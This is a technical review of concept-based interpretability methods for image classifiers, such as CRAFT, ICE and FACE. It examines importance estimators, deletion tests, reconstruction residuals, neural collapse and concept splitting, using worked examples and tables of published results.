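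Accuracy can also recover partway through a deletion test. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tests features from a video model using a linear probe that recognizes actions. The researchers ranked features by the absolute value of the probe's weights and set the top ones to zero, then deleted the same number of random features as a control. With one dictionary, deleting the top 500 features reduced accuracy from 19.3% to 8.5%, but accuracy partly recovered along the way, when 100 features had been deleted. The paper's explanation is that the ranking mixes features with positive and negative weights, so some deletions remove evidence against the right answer. The curves also differed between dictionaries under the same ranking rule, so a steep curve may reflect how the dictionary concentrates information as well as how good the estimator is.

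A single run of the head provides all the outputs, so there is little reason to choose only one. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) blurs the image patch associated with a feature, and a random patch for comparison. For each blurred image, it records the logit and probability of the true class, the margin, the confidence in the originally predicted class, and whether the prediction changes. If an estimator ranks first on the logit but not on the margin, it has probably found concepts that the class shares with competing classes.

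### One order per image or one per class

An estimator can rank the concepts separately for each image or once for the whole class. Suppose that the bias is zero and two images have these contributions:

| | A | B | C | Best order | Area in best order | Area in class order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image 1 | 6 | 1 | 0 | A, B, C | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Image 2 | 0 | 1 | 4 | C, B, A | 3.5 | 8.5 |
| Mean | 3 | 1 | 2 | A, C, B | 4 | 7 |

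The class order A, C, B comes from the mean contributions and is the best single order for the two images together. Its average area is 7, compared with 4 when each image has its own order. In image 2, the first deletion removes a concept that the image doesn't contain. Both rankings use exact contributions, so estimation error doesn't cause the gap.

A TCAV score is a share of the images in a class, so it can only rank concepts for the whole class, whereas a Sobol index can be computed for each image. Fel and colleagues don't say whether the CRAFT test ranked concepts by Sobol index for each image or for the whole class. If they ranked them for each image, part of the advantage over TCAV came from that choice. A fair comparison would average the Sobol indices over the class before ranking, or replace TCAV with the slope for each image.

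### What happens when coefficients go to zero

Kumar and Ahuja reject deletion tests altogether, for two reasons. The first is that setting a concept's coefficient to zero may not remove the concept completely, or may disturb others. Suppose a large dictionary contains separate vectors for "fur", "grass" and "fur on grass", and the autoencoder represents a dog on a lawn with the third alone. Deleting "fur" then changes nothing, although the picture shows fur. The result is correct for that coefficient, but a reader could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignores fur.

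They also object that deletion can produce unrealistic activations, for which the output of a nonlinear head may be arbitrary. This objection applies to CRAFT's masks too. Kumar and Ahuja cite an extreme case from research on pixel and feature attribution, in which researchers altered a model's behaviour only on unrealistic inputs. The altered model used a feature on real data, but explanations based on perturbed inputs did not reveal it. Results for an unaltered classifier are unlikely to be so systematically misleading, but the example shows that a model can behave well on real images and still produce any result in a deletion test.

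This second objection doesn't apply to a logit at the penultimate layer, where the head is linear. It matters at earlier layers, where the activation is usually still close to the original after one deletion out of 25, but may resemble nothing in the training data after 20. Insertion starts from an empty activation, so its first steps, which matter most for the ranking, are the least realistic. At earlier layers, the start of the deletion curve and the end of the insertion curve therefore deserve the most weight.

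Replacing a concept's coefficient with its dataset average instead of zero keeps activations closer to their usual range. However, a concept already at its average then appears unimportant, even if the prediction depends on it. Combining averages may also produce a mixture that no photograph would, such as average amounts of both fur and grass.

### Comparing whole methods

Kumar and Ahuja propose a measure without deletion, called Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF). It multiplies each concept's coefficient by its importance, adds the products for each class, and compares the sums with the network's logits. They applied it to seven methods with five concepts per class. On the Caltech-101 network, three of the results were:

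| Method | Mean logit error | Probability error |
|---|---|---|
| ICE | 3.33 | 0.628 |
| CRAFT | 3.19 | 0.878 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 1.04 | 0.195 |

ICE does better than CRAFT on probabilities and slightly worse on logits, so here too the choice of output affects the ranking.

These results don't show that ICE's average slope is a better importance score than CRAFT's Sobol index. SURF defines importance as the effect of one unit of a concept on the logit, which is what ICE's weight measures at the last layer. A Sobol index measures a share of variance and wasn't designed to predict the logit, so it can score badly on SURF even when it ranks the concepts sensibly. In the running example, doubling the coefficient of concept C lowers the real logit by 8 but raises a SURF prediction based on Sobol indices by 2.2.

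SURF also scores the dictionary and the importances together. Kumar and Ahuja attribute much of the error to concepts that come from the images of one class and cannot represent images of other classes, a problem no importance score can fix. Comparisons such as Bhusal and colleagues' test of their method against ICE and CRAFT on three image datasets likewise change the dictionary along with other parts of the method. A test of the estimator alone has to compare scores for the same concepts at the same layer. Kumar and Ahuja's objection to unrealistic activations matters more at intermediate layers, but SURF, their alternative, cannot be used there because it works only with a linear head.

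### Tests on large dictionaries

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted sparse-autoencoder concepts from B-cos versions of DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50, using eight images from each of 50 ImageNet classes. They held the dictionary fixed and included early layers. Their network's own contributions performed better in this test than both the plain gradient and Sobol indices.

The size of the dictionaries put Sobol indices at a disadvantage. With 8,192 or 16,384 concepts, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues could use only 4 designs instead of CRAFT's 32, and even these took more than 32,000 runs per image. For a linear head and ordinary random masks, cutting the designs from 32 to 4 raises the standard error of the index's numerator from about 21% to 59% of its value. Much of the computation was probably unnecessary, because a concept that is absent from an image always has a Sobol index of zero and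 needs no masks. On a 7-by-7 grid with 16 active concepts per position, at most 784 concepts can be present, so 32,000 runs would be enough for 40 designs. The saving would be smaller at early layers, where the grid is finer.

The plain gradient was also at a disadvantage because it can rank absent concepts highest, and when there are thousands of concepts, many are absent from any given image.

A few concepts in these dictionaries were active in every image, and at an early layer, deleting them made accuracy collapse almost immediately. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues suspect that these concepts encode the average activation. When they repeated the test without deleting these concepts, accuracy no longer collapsed, but the contributions still gave the steepest curves. The second test is better evidence for the contributions than the initial collapse, because concepts present in every image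 work much like a bias.

Searches found no study from 2025 or 2026 that compares Sobol indices, occlusion and integrated gradients on the same concepts at intermediate layers of an image classifier. The 2023 comparison by Fel and colleagues comes closest, since it covers eight of nine estimators, which must include at least two of these three. For language models, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares integrated gradients, gradient times activation, and two kinds of removal (setting a feature to zero or to its average). One statistic, calculated from each measure's top 50 features in Llama-3.1-8B, was 39.5% with either kind of removal, but 17.0% with gradient times activation and 11.0% with integrated gradients, so the measures must have selected different features.

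### Checks against a known answer

Deletion tests compare an estimator's scores with the effects of deletion, which are themselves open to dispute. With synthetic data, researchers can decide in advance what should matter. In *CENDRe*, Holzapfel, Posada Moreno and Trimpe (2026) mark the patterns that distinguish the classes in artificial time series, then check whether the concepts that match these patterns get higher importance than the rest. Their method did better on this check than earlier methods. But the check assumes that the trained network relies on the marked patterns, and it may have learned an unintended shortcut instead.

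Measuring the effect of each feature avoids this assumption. *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) describes tests with eight pairs of synthetic features, such as red and green rectangles. The researchers control how the features are linked to the label, and compare the importance of named concepts with measured causal effects. For two pairs, the names they expected were not significantly important, but other words were, such as "bars" for striped shapes. These two pairs are weaker evidence than the other six, because choosing the words after seeing the scores makes agreement easier to reach.

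Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed check in *ICON decomposition*. They trained 90 networks on simulated images of simple shapes, and changed each concept in the simulator to measure the share of a layer's variance it caused. Of the 100 available concepts, 85 had a true importance of exactly zero. Their method, ICON, estimates these shares from the activations while accounting for correlations between concepts. They compared it with seven other methods, using an error measure that runs from 0 (exact recovery) to 1 (complete disagreement).

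| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven others |
|---|---|---|
| Two before the logit | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One before the logit | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Logit | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The seven competing methods include linear probes and concept activation vectors, but not Sobol indices, occlusion or integrated gradients. The researchers supplied the concepts instead of finding them by factorizing the activations. At the two inner layers, a concept's true importance is its share of what the layer encodes, not its effect on the class score.

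At the inner layers, 65–79% of the competing methods' error came from confounders, which influence both the image and the outcome, and irrelevant concepts that were correlated with relevant ones. As this correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew 8- to 12-fold. In a test on skin-cancer images, Rane and colleagues inserted a microscope artifact that the network had never seen in training. When the artifact often appeared with melanoma, a probe assigned it up to 12% of the total importance, while ICON assigned it less than 1% in the last two layers.

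Occlusion and Sobol indices are less prone to this error because they change one coefficient at a time. If the head does not use a concept's direction, changing the coefficient has no effect on the output, however often the concept appears alongside the class. But factorization can reintroduce the error if the artifact and the lesion always occur together, because NMF may combine them in one vector, which every estimator will then score as a single concept.

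## Do the scores describe the original classifier or only its reconstruction?

In the 2023 framework of Fel and colleagues, every estimator runs the head on the rebuilt activation uVᵀ, not on the encoder's activation a. The original forms of TCAV and ICE take derivatives at a instead. The concept deletion and insertion tests also use uVᵀ, so an estimator can score perfectly on them even if the head classifies uVᵀ differently from a.

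### The term that the concepts leave out

The residual is r = a − uVᵀ. With a linear head, Zhang and colleagues write the original logit as

logit = u_1 (v_1 · w) + … + u_k (v_k · w) + r · w + b

The contributions and the bias give the logit of the rebuilt activation, and r · w is the part that no concept accounts for.

Concepts A, B and C could not exactly rebuild the activation (10, 0, 8). The best coefficients were about 0.67, 0 and 4.33, which left a residual of (0.67, −0.67, −0.67), only 9% as long as the activation. We now add a rival class with weights (−½, 1, 0) and a bias of −½.

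| | First class | Rival class |
|---|---|---|
| Concept A | 2.00 | 0.33 |
| Concept C | −8.67 | −4.33 |
| Bias | 1.00 | −0.50 |
| Rebuilt logit | −5.67 | −4.50 |
| Residual term | 0.67 | −1.00 |
| Original logit | −5.00 | −5.50 |

The classifier chooses the first class from the original activation but the rival from the rebuilt one. The two contributions therefore can't fully explain why it chose the first class, because the concepts alone don't produce that decision.

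The contributions in the table are still correct, because with a linear head they are exact parts of the original logit. But they are incomplete without r · w, and listing it as one more row takes almost no extra work. If r · w is larger than the leading concepts' contributions, a ranking without it omits the main reason for the score.

With a nonlinear head, leaving out the residual can change the concepts' scores. Suppose the output is max(z, 0), and z is a sum in which one concept contributes 3, the other concepts −4 and the residual 2. For the original activation, z is 1, and removing the concept lowers the output from 1 to 0. For the rebuilt activation, z is −1, so the output is 0 with or without the concept, and occlusion gives the concept a score of 0. Adding the residual back in every run would restore the score of 1 without any extra runs, but the residual may contain traces of the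 concept that occlusion is meant to remove.

### How much of an activation do the concepts rebuild?

Fel and colleagues measured the quality of three kinds of dictionary at the penultimate layer of three networks, using ten ImageNet classes with 16,000 images each. Each cell gives the results for EfficientNetV2, ResNet50 and MobileNetV2, in that order.

| Measure | PCA | K-means | NMF |
|---|---|---|---|
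| Relative error (lower is better) | 0.60 / 0.54 / 0.73 | 0.72 / 0.66 / 0.84 | 0.63 / 0.57 / 0.75 |
| Sparsity (higher is better) | 0 / 0 / 0 | 0.95 / 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.68 / 0.44 / 0.64 |
| Instability (lower is better) | 0.41 / 0.38 / 0.43 | 0.07 / 0.08 / 0.04 | 0.17 / 0.14 / 0.16 |
| Mismatch between distributions (lower is better) | 0.47 / 0.17 / 0.24 | 0.46 / 0.21 / 0.33 | 0.38 / 0.21 / 0.24 |
| Distance from real activations (lower is better) | 2.44 / 0.36 / 0.16 | 1.76 / 0.29 / 0.15 | 1.98 / 0.29 / 0.15 |

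Relative error is the size of the residual divided by the size of the activation. NMF's relative error of 0.57 on ResNet50 means that the residual accounts for about a third of the activation's squared length. For MobileNetV2, the residual accounts for more than half of the squared length. These residuals are far larger than the 9% that was enough to change the class in the example.

Switching to another factorization would barely reduce the error, since even PCA's error, the lowest possible, is only 0.02 to 0.03 below NMF's. Most of the error comes from using only a few concepts to represent a layer with hundreds or thousands of entries.

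Sparsity is the share of coefficients that are zero. (The paper defines it as the share that are nonzero, but k-means uses only one concept per activation, so it could not score 0.95 under that definition.) Instability measures how much the concept vectors change when the method runs on different subsets of the images. The last two rows measure how closely rebuilt activations resemble real ones. The first compares them as whole populations, and the second measures the distance from each rebuilt activation to the nearest real one. Fel and colleagues conclude that NMF is the best compromise. It is much more stable than PCA and rebuilds activations more accurately than k-means, and on two of the networks its rebuilt activations are as close to real ones as k-means' are.

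None of these measures uses the head. Only the component of the residual along w affects the logit, so a small residual can change the logit much more than a large one. Measuring this effect for a given dictionary requires running the head on the reconstructed activations.

### Does the rebuilt activation give the same prediction?

Zhang and colleagues did this for ICE. They factorized the last convolutional block of two ResNet50 networks, one trained on the 1,000 ImageNet classes and one on 200 species of birds, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. They recorded how often the predicted class stayed the same, and how far the logit of the true class moved:

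relative logit error = Σ |original logit − rebuilt logit| / Σ |original logit|

Both results improved as the number of concepts grew. PCA did best and clustering worst, with NMF close to PCA but falling further behind as concepts were added. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from the rebuilt activations lowered accuracy by 2–5% for NMF and PCA. Zhang and colleagues point out that where accurate explanations are essential, users could accept this loss and use the approximate model as the classifier. That classifier would have no residual, so the concepts would leave nothing out.

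The class comparison was fairly lenient because each prediction had only five candidate classes, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

Good fidelity on this test also doesn't validate the importance scores, because the test doesn't use them. When Kumar and Ahuja gave their perfect explanation random importances, ICE's measure still showed 100% agreement and zero error. The completeness measure behind ConceptSHAP has a related weakness. It trains a network with about a million parameters, which is evidently large enough to recover the classifier's prediction from meaningless directions. When Kumar and Ahuja randomized the whole explanation, one version of that network still matched the classifier's top class 97.6% of the time.

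### Adding the prediction to the factorization

Bhusal and colleagues published FACE in October 2025 and presented it at the NeurIPS conference. Its penalty for changed predictions is a second term in the NMF objective:

minimize ½ ‖G − UVᵀ‖² + λ KL(p‖q) subject to U ≥ 0 and V ≥ 0

Here p is the list of class probabilities for the original activation, q is the list for the rebuilt one, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far q is from p:

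KL(p‖q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

The KL divergence is zero when the two lists are identical. If the earlier example has only those two classes, the change of predicted class corresponds to a KL divergence of 0.33.

The usual NMF solvers can't handle this penalty, so Bhusal and colleagues use gradient descent and set any negative entry to zero after each step. They start from a factorization based on singular value decomposition and keep the encoder and head fixed. The optimization takes about half a minute for one class with 1,500 images.

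They justify the penalty with Pinsker's inequality:

Σ_j |p_j − q_j| ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q))

A small KL therefore keeps all the probabilities close to their original values. But the inequality applies to whatever KL the solver reaches, so it doesn't ensure that the KL will be small. It also doesn't always guarantee that the predicted class stays the same. For the predicted class to change, the sum on the left must be at least as large as the gap in probability between that class and the next most likely one. For an image with a KL of 0.22, FACE's average on ImageNet, the right-hand side is 0.66, so the predicted class is guaranteed to stay the same only if that gap is more than 66 percentage points.

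The KL divergence can also be zero when the reconstructed logits are wrong. Adding 10 to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a dictionary could match p exactly and still leave 10 units of each logit in the residual. It would fully explain why one class scored higher than another, but not why that class's logit was so high.

More importantly, the inequality compares only two activations, the original and the fully rebuilt one. An importance score depends on how the output changes when concepts become weaker or disappear, and matching the starting point doesn't ensure that those changes are right. Bhusal and colleagues argue that the penalty also makes the softmax nearly linear around the rebuilt activation, but matching the probabilities at one point doesn't change how the softmax curves there.

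### What FACE achieved

Bhusal and colleagues compared FACE with ICE and CRAFT on ImageNet, COCO (photographs of everyday scenes) and CelebA (celebrity faces, here in four classes such as "gray hair"). They used 25 concepts and only images that the network had classified correctly, so any wrong prediction came from the reconstruction. On a ResNet-34, the network classified only 40% of COCO "Train" images correctly from CRAFT's reconstructed activations. With FACE's, it was 100% accurate for every class. On MobileNetV2, CRAFT had low accuracy for both "Train" and "Church".

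Each cell below gives the result for ResNet-34, then MobileNetV2. Insertion and deletion track accuracy, and deletion is the area above the curve, so higher is better for both. The Gini index is high when a few concepts have most of the importance.

| Dataset | Method | Squared error | KL | Insertion | Deletion | Gini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 / 0.117 | 0.359 / 0.469 | 0.908 / 0.916 | 0.484 / 0.346 | 0.537 / 0.605 |
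| ImageNet | CRAFT | 0.451 / 0.191 | 0.240 / 0.400 | 0.932 / 0.886 | 0.752 / 0.646 | 0.835 / 0.805 |
| ImageNet | FACE | 0.497 / 0.180 | 0.220 / 0.221 | 0.969 / 0.974 | 0.891 / 0.882 | 0.895 / 0.947 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 / 0.111 | 0.596 / 0.631 | 0.883 / 0.906 | 0.632 / 0.485 | 0.623 / 0.622 |
| COCO | CRAFT | 0.457 / 0.192 | 0.600 / 0.793 | 0.861 / 0.764 | 0.691 / 0.571 | 0.874 / 0.874 |
| COCO | FACE | 0.462 / 0.166 | 0.458 / 0.296 | 0.971 / 0.974 | 0.894 / 0.905 | 0.947 / 0.949 |
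| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 / 0.135 | 0.212 / 0.121 | 0.910 / 0.858 | 0.365 / 0.385 | 0.662 / 0.728 |
| CelebA | CRAFT | 0.498 / 0.247 | 0.110 / 0.160 | 0.953 / 0.960 | 0.604 / 0.592 | 0.901 / 0.911 |
| CelebA | FACE | 0.375 / 0.156 | 0.021 / 0.022 | 0.971 / 0.978 | 0.635 / 0.649 | 0.928 / 0.932 |

ICE always has the lowest squared error and FACE the lowest KL. On ImageNet, ICE reconstructs the activations more accurately than CRAFT but preserves the predictions less well, which confirms that a small residual does not guarantee a faithful prediction.

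FACE's lead in insertion and deletion is harder to interpret because both measures depend on the classifier's initial accuracy on the rebuilt activations. If that accuracy is 40%, deletion can remove at most 40 percentage points, which caps the deletion score at about 0.38 even if the concepts are in the best possible order. Part of FACE's lead may therefore come from better reconstruction rather than better concepts at the top of the ranking. FACE also keeps CRAFT's Sobol scoring, so its results are not evidence for or against that estimator.

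### Is the penalty responsible?

Bhusal and colleagues varied the penalty λ over many orders of magnitude. They report that a small value, such as 10⁻⁵, clearly improved insertion and deletion on ImageNet and COCO, but that both fell sharply once λ reached about 1,000. On CelebA, both kept improving up to about 10⁵, perhaps because matching four probabilities is easier than matching a thousand. The effect also varied by class, as a strong penalty worsened results for "cassette" and "chainsaw" but hardly changed those for "parachute".

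The KL measurements on ImageNet don't fit this account well. The average KL was 0.302 at every setting from λ = 10⁻²⁵, which is effectively no penalty, to λ = 10⁻⁵. It then rose to 0.476 at λ = 1 and 1.744 at λ = 10⁵. A heavier penalty could never increase the KL if the solver found the true minimum each time, so it must sometimes have missed it. Even the lowest of these values is higher than the main comparison's 0.220 for FACE and 0.240 for CRAFT, although the network, number of images and number of concepts were nominally the same.

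At λ = 10⁻⁵, a KL of 0.3 adds only 0.000003 to the objective, far less than the change of 0.001 at which the solver stops. The starting point seems to matter much more than the KL term. For the class "golf", replacing FACE's usual start with a random one raised the KL from 0.09 to 1.49 and lowered the deletion score from 0.92 to 0.39. CRAFT minimizes only squared error, yet FACE's squared error is lower in four of the six comparisons, which also suggests that the starting point matters. If both methods factorized the same activations, CRAFT's solver must have stopped at a poor solution.

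FACE's gains on ImageNet and COCO may therefore come largely from its solver and starting point. The penalty probably contributed more on CelebA, where Bhusal and colleagues set λ to 10⁵ and the KL fell to about 0.02. Running the same solver from the same start with λ = 0 would show how much the penalty contributes.

Penalizing the squared difference between logits gave a KL of 0.315, worse than CRAFT's, but a deletion score of 0.824, better than CRAFT's 0.752. So a lower KL doesn't necessarily mean a better deletion score.

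Bhusal and colleagues did no user study, so it is unknown whether people find FACE's concepts understandable. They list this as a limitation, since the penalty could change how readable the concepts are. For "gray hair", CRAFT's top concept was hair and FACE's was facial features. Bhusal and colleagues conclude that the classifier relies on the face. The low KL only weakly supports this, since it shows that 25 concepts together preserve the prediction but not that the first one is the most important.

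### Two exact dictionaries, two rankings

A perfect reconstruction wouldn't settle the ranking either. Suppose that every crop in a small dataset shows both fur and grass, and that the activations are (2, 1) and (1, 2). One dictionary contains (1, 0) for fur and (0, 1) for grass. Another contains (2, 1) for "mostly fur" and (1, 2) for "mostly grass". Both rebuild both crops exactly with non-negative coefficients. With class weights (1, −1) and no bias, the first crop has a logit of 1:

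| Dictionary | First contribution | Second contribution | Sobol indices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fur, grass | 2 | −1 | 0.8 and 0.2 |
| Mostly fur, mostly grass | 1 | 0 | 1 and 0 |

Grass counts against the class with the first dictionary, but no concept does with the second. Neither ranking is wrong, because the classifier is the same and the residual is zero in both cases. Including crops of fur alone and grass alone would rule out the second dictionary, which is one reason to factorize a large and varied set of crops.

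With real data, NMF's solutions are fairly stable but not identical. If the instability score is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between matching vectors, NMF's 0.14 on ResNet50 corresponds to an angle of about 31 degrees. A difference that large can reverse a concept's effect, since a vector at 80 degrees to the class weights raises the logit slightly, but one at 111 degrees lowers it. Concepts that point clearly towards or away from the class weights are less likely to reverse. Since Fel and colleagues can't guarantee that CRAFT's factorization is unique, it makes sense to repeat it on different subsets of images, match the concepts and compare their scores as well as their vectors.

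### How the number of concepts changes the ranking

The number of concepts must also be chosen, and Kumar and Ahuja note that earlier work chooses it arbitrarily. They propose choosing it with SURF, their measure of how well concepts and importances together predict the logits. Bhusal and colleagues tried 5 to 50 concepts and found that insertion and deletion scores improved sharply up to 25 and then levelled off. The Gini index kept rising, but it rises whenever the added concepts have little importance. For example, two equally important concepts have an index of 0, and adding two with zero importance raises it to 0.5.

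Splitting a concept lowers its combined Sobol index, as it did for A, and can also change which concept comes first. In the running example, C has the highest index. Suppose that one more concept splits C into two equal halves that contribute −4 each:

| Concept | Sobol index before | Sobol index after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 36/116 = 0.31 | 36/84 = 0.43 |
| B | 16/116 = 0.14 | 16/84 = 0.19 |
| C | 64/116 = 0.55 | 16/84 = 0.19 for each half |

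A now comes first, although neither the classifier nor A's contribution has changed. The halves of C have a combined index of 0.38 instead of 0.55. In general, if a concept has index S and splits into m equal parts, their combined index with a linear head is

(S/m) / (1 − S + S/m)

If C had ten parts, its combined index would be only 0.11. A theme that varies a lot takes up many concept vectors, so it can look unimportant compared with a uniform theme that fits in one.

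A smaller dictionary can hide the strongest influences on the logit, and adding up contributions doesn't solve this. If A and C always occur in the same proportion, NMF can merge them into one concept without making the reconstruction worse. Their contributions of 6 and −8 then appear as a single contribution of −2, so B, which contributes 4, has the largest contribution in absolute value and a Sobol index of 0.8.

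## Which layer should be factorized, and when should a concept be split?

A user has to choose which layer to factorize as well as the number of concepts. In tests on a ResNet50, both the dictionaries and the importance scores improved towards the last layer. But late layers also bring the images of a class closer together, which can merge distinct themes into one uninterpretable concept. CRAFT therefore starts at a late layer and splits the unclear concepts at an earlier one.

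### Why the last layer does well in tests

ACE, ICE and CRAFT usually factorize a deep layer. For ICE, Zhang and colleagues reasoned that deep layers represent higher-level concepts while early ones represent edges and textures, and that factorizing a deep layer leaves a shorter head, which is easier to approximate. If the head is linear, ICE's weights are exact. Zhang and colleagues assumed that the last layer was best without testing this.

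Fel and colleagues (2023) compared layers by factorizing the output of each of four blocks of a ResNet50 with PCA, k-means and NMF, then measuring reconstruction, sparsity, stability and realism at each block. Results tended to be best at the last block. C-Deletion, C-Insertion and C-μFidelity, averaged over eight importance estimators, also improved toward the last block.

Both trends are weaker evidence for factorizing the last layer than they seem. Four estimators are provably optimal with a linear head, and at least three of them were among the eight, so the average at the last layer was bound to be high. At earlier blocks, deletion produces unrealistic activations, which may also contribute to a poor result.

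A different weakness of the extraction measures is that several improve when activations become more alike, even if the concepts become no clearer. If every image of a class had the same activation, a single concept would reconstruct all the activations perfectly, come out the same in every run, and account for the whole logit apart from the bias. However, the user would learn nothing from it beyond the name of the class.

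### Neural collapse

Classifiers approach this extreme if training continues long enough, as Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) showed in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. The terminal phase begins when the network makes no more errors on its training images. During this phase, four things happen at the last layer:

- The activations of all training images in a class converge to their average, the class mean.
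- The class means, measured from the overall mean, become equally long and equally far apart. With C classes, the cosine of the angle between any two of them approaches −1/(C − 1).
- The weight vector of each class comes to point in the same direction as its class mean, again measured from the overall mean.
- The network increasingly chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

Papyan and colleagues call this neural collapse. They trained three kinds of network on seven datasets, including ImageNet, and measured the first property by

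Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of activations within classes, Σ_B is the covariance of the class means, Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix, and † marks a pseudoinverse. This number kept falling long after the training errors had disappeared.

The CRAFT paper by Fel and colleagues uses the term amalgamation for the blending of concepts in later layers. The network has to make its classes linearly separable by the final layer, so it gradually draws the activations within each class together, which blends that class's concepts. Suppose that at an earlier layer, crops of parachute canopies have the activation (6, 0) and crops of harnesses have (0, 6). A single concept vector would leave half of the total squared length unexplained, so NMF needs two. If the last layer turns these activations into (10.1, 9.9) and (9.9, 10.1), the single vector (10, 10) approximates both with an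 error of 1% of their length. A user who looks at the crops that score highest on that vector sees a mixture of canopies and harnesses.

### How far do ordinary classifiers collapse?

The classifiers that people use CRAFT to explain probably stop well short of full collapse. Papyan and colleagues trained on only 600 images per ImageNet class and without data augmentation, which means randomly cropping or otherwise altering the training images. Their ResNet152 reached a test accuracy of 64.45%, while the standard ResNet50 that Zhang and colleagues explained has an accuracy of 76.15%. In *Hypernym Bias*, Malashin, Yachnaya and Mullin (2025) observed only moderate convergence to collapse on ImageNet, and none when augmentation kept the training accuracy below 100%. The augmentation that makes crops suitable inputs for CRAFT therefore also works against collapse.

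*On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) likewise found no strong evidence of collapse in a ResNet-50 trained for the usual number of steps on two image datasets. NMF leaves large residuals at the last layer of a ResNet-50, which also suggests a lack of collapse, since the residuals would be small if the activations of a class were nearly identical.

Even a collapsed layer can preserve distinctions within a class. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten image classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as airplanes with dogs. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it collapsed, then clustered the images within each pair by the small differences that remained in their representations. A linear classifier trained on the resulting labels reached over 93% accuracy on the original ten classes, about the same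 as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels.

In the parachute example, the difference between canopies and harnesses is also still present at the last layer, but it is only 0.2 in each entry. A second vector would reduce NMF's squared error by only 0.01% of the activations' squared length. NMF may therefore merge two concepts even when the network's activations still distinguish them.

It is also unclear how far back a user has to go to find concepts that are still separate. *Neural Collapse in the Intermediate Hidden Layers of Classification Neural Networks* (Parker, Onal and colleagues, 2023) measured collapse throughout three networks on five datasets of small images. Collapse generally increased with depth, and *Topological Neural Collapse* (2026) also describes it as weaker in intermediate layers. But most of the reduction in variation within classes happened in the shallower layers,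 while the later ones mainly moved the class means apart. If large networks behave the same way, going back one block would recover little of that variation. CIFAR-100 was an exception, because training did not significantly reduce the variation within its 100 classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes and may resemble CIFAR-100 more than the simpler datasets.

### Splitting a concept

CRAFT does not require the user to find one layer that suits every concept. It applies the same factorization repeatedly:

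1. Factorize the crops of a class at a late layer and look for a concept j that is hard to interpret.
2. Keep the crops whose coefficient u_j is above the 90th percentile, which are the top 10% for that concept.
3. Run these crops through a shorter encoder g′, which stops at an earlier layer.
4. Factorize the new activations with NMF. Each resulting vector is a sub-concept, and its strongest crops show what it represents.
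5. Repeat from an even earlier layer if a sub-concept is still unclear.

Fel and colleagues illustrate this with the class "parachute". If a user has 5,000 parachute crops, the second step keeps 500. If the unclear concept mixes canopies and harnesses, as in the example above, the earlier layer still separates them, so NMF can give each its own vector. Fel and colleagues point out that ordinary concept extraction is already such a step, since it divides images that belong together at the logits into concepts at the previous layer.

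The 10% cutoff favors strong examples. In the 2023 tests on ResNet50, each NMF concept was present to some degree in 56% of the crops on average. The cutoff would discard more than four fifths of these crops, along with any variant of the concept that always has low coefficients.

Deciding whether to split a concept is subjective, because CRAFT has no numerical test for whether a person understands it. The concept's importance is a useful second criterion, since an unclear concept that hardly affects the logit may not be worth splitting.

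### Do people find the sub-concepts clearer?

Fel and colleagues tested this on 73 unpaid volunteers. Thirty-six worked in machine learning and had answered an announcement at the researchers' own laboratory or company, and the other 37 had no expertise in the field.

The first test measured how coherent the groups of crops were. Participants saw five crops from one class and had to find the intruder, which came from a different concept. Each person did this 15 times with concepts and 15 times with sub-concepts. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. In the second test, participants saw a crop that belonged to both a sub-concept and its parent, and chose which of the two groups it fitted better. Each person made 15 such choices.

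| | Experts | Laypeople |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders found among concepts | 70.2% | 61.1% |
| Intruders found among sub-concepts | 74.8% (p = 0.18) | 67.0% (p = 0.043) |
| Choices in favor of the sub-concept | 76.1% (p < 0.001) | 75.0% (p < 0.001) |

The gain in the intruder test was small, at less than one extra intruder identified per person. Only the laypeople's gain was statistically significant, but the experts' gain was similar in size, so the test is weak evidence that splitting helps only laypeople.

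The second test produced a clearer result but was easier to pass. The crop people were shown came from the sub-concept's crops, which are a narrower selection than the parent's, so it would tend to look more like them. But if the split had been random, people would have chosen the sub-concept only about half the time. Their preference for the sub-concept therefore shows that the sub-concepts reflect differences people can see.

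These tests don't show that the earlier layer was responsible, because recursion also restricts the crops to the top 10% and adds concept vectors, and either change could make the groups more coherent. Factorizing the same selected crops again at the original layer would have separated the layer's effect from the effects of these changes.

### What splitting does to importance

When the user moves the cut to an earlier layer, the head also includes the nonlinear layers between the old cut and the new one. The optimality proof then no longer applies, sub-concepts can interact, and their scores may not add up to the parent concept's score.

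Suppose that "canopy" is the only concept in a crop, with a coefficient of 1 and a contribution of 6 to the logit. At an earlier layer it has two sub-concepts, fabric and a curved edge, with coefficients s_1 and s_2. The layers in between compute the canopy's coefficient as

u = max(0, s_1 + s_2 − 1)

This is a ReLU with a negative bias. The canopy's coefficient is 1 if both sub-concepts have a coefficient of 1, and 0 if either is missing.

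| Estimator | Canopy | Each sub-concept | Sum of the sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Gradient times input | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Total Sobol index | 1 | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Removing either sub-concept removes the canopy, so occlusion gives each the full 6, while integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the 6 between them.

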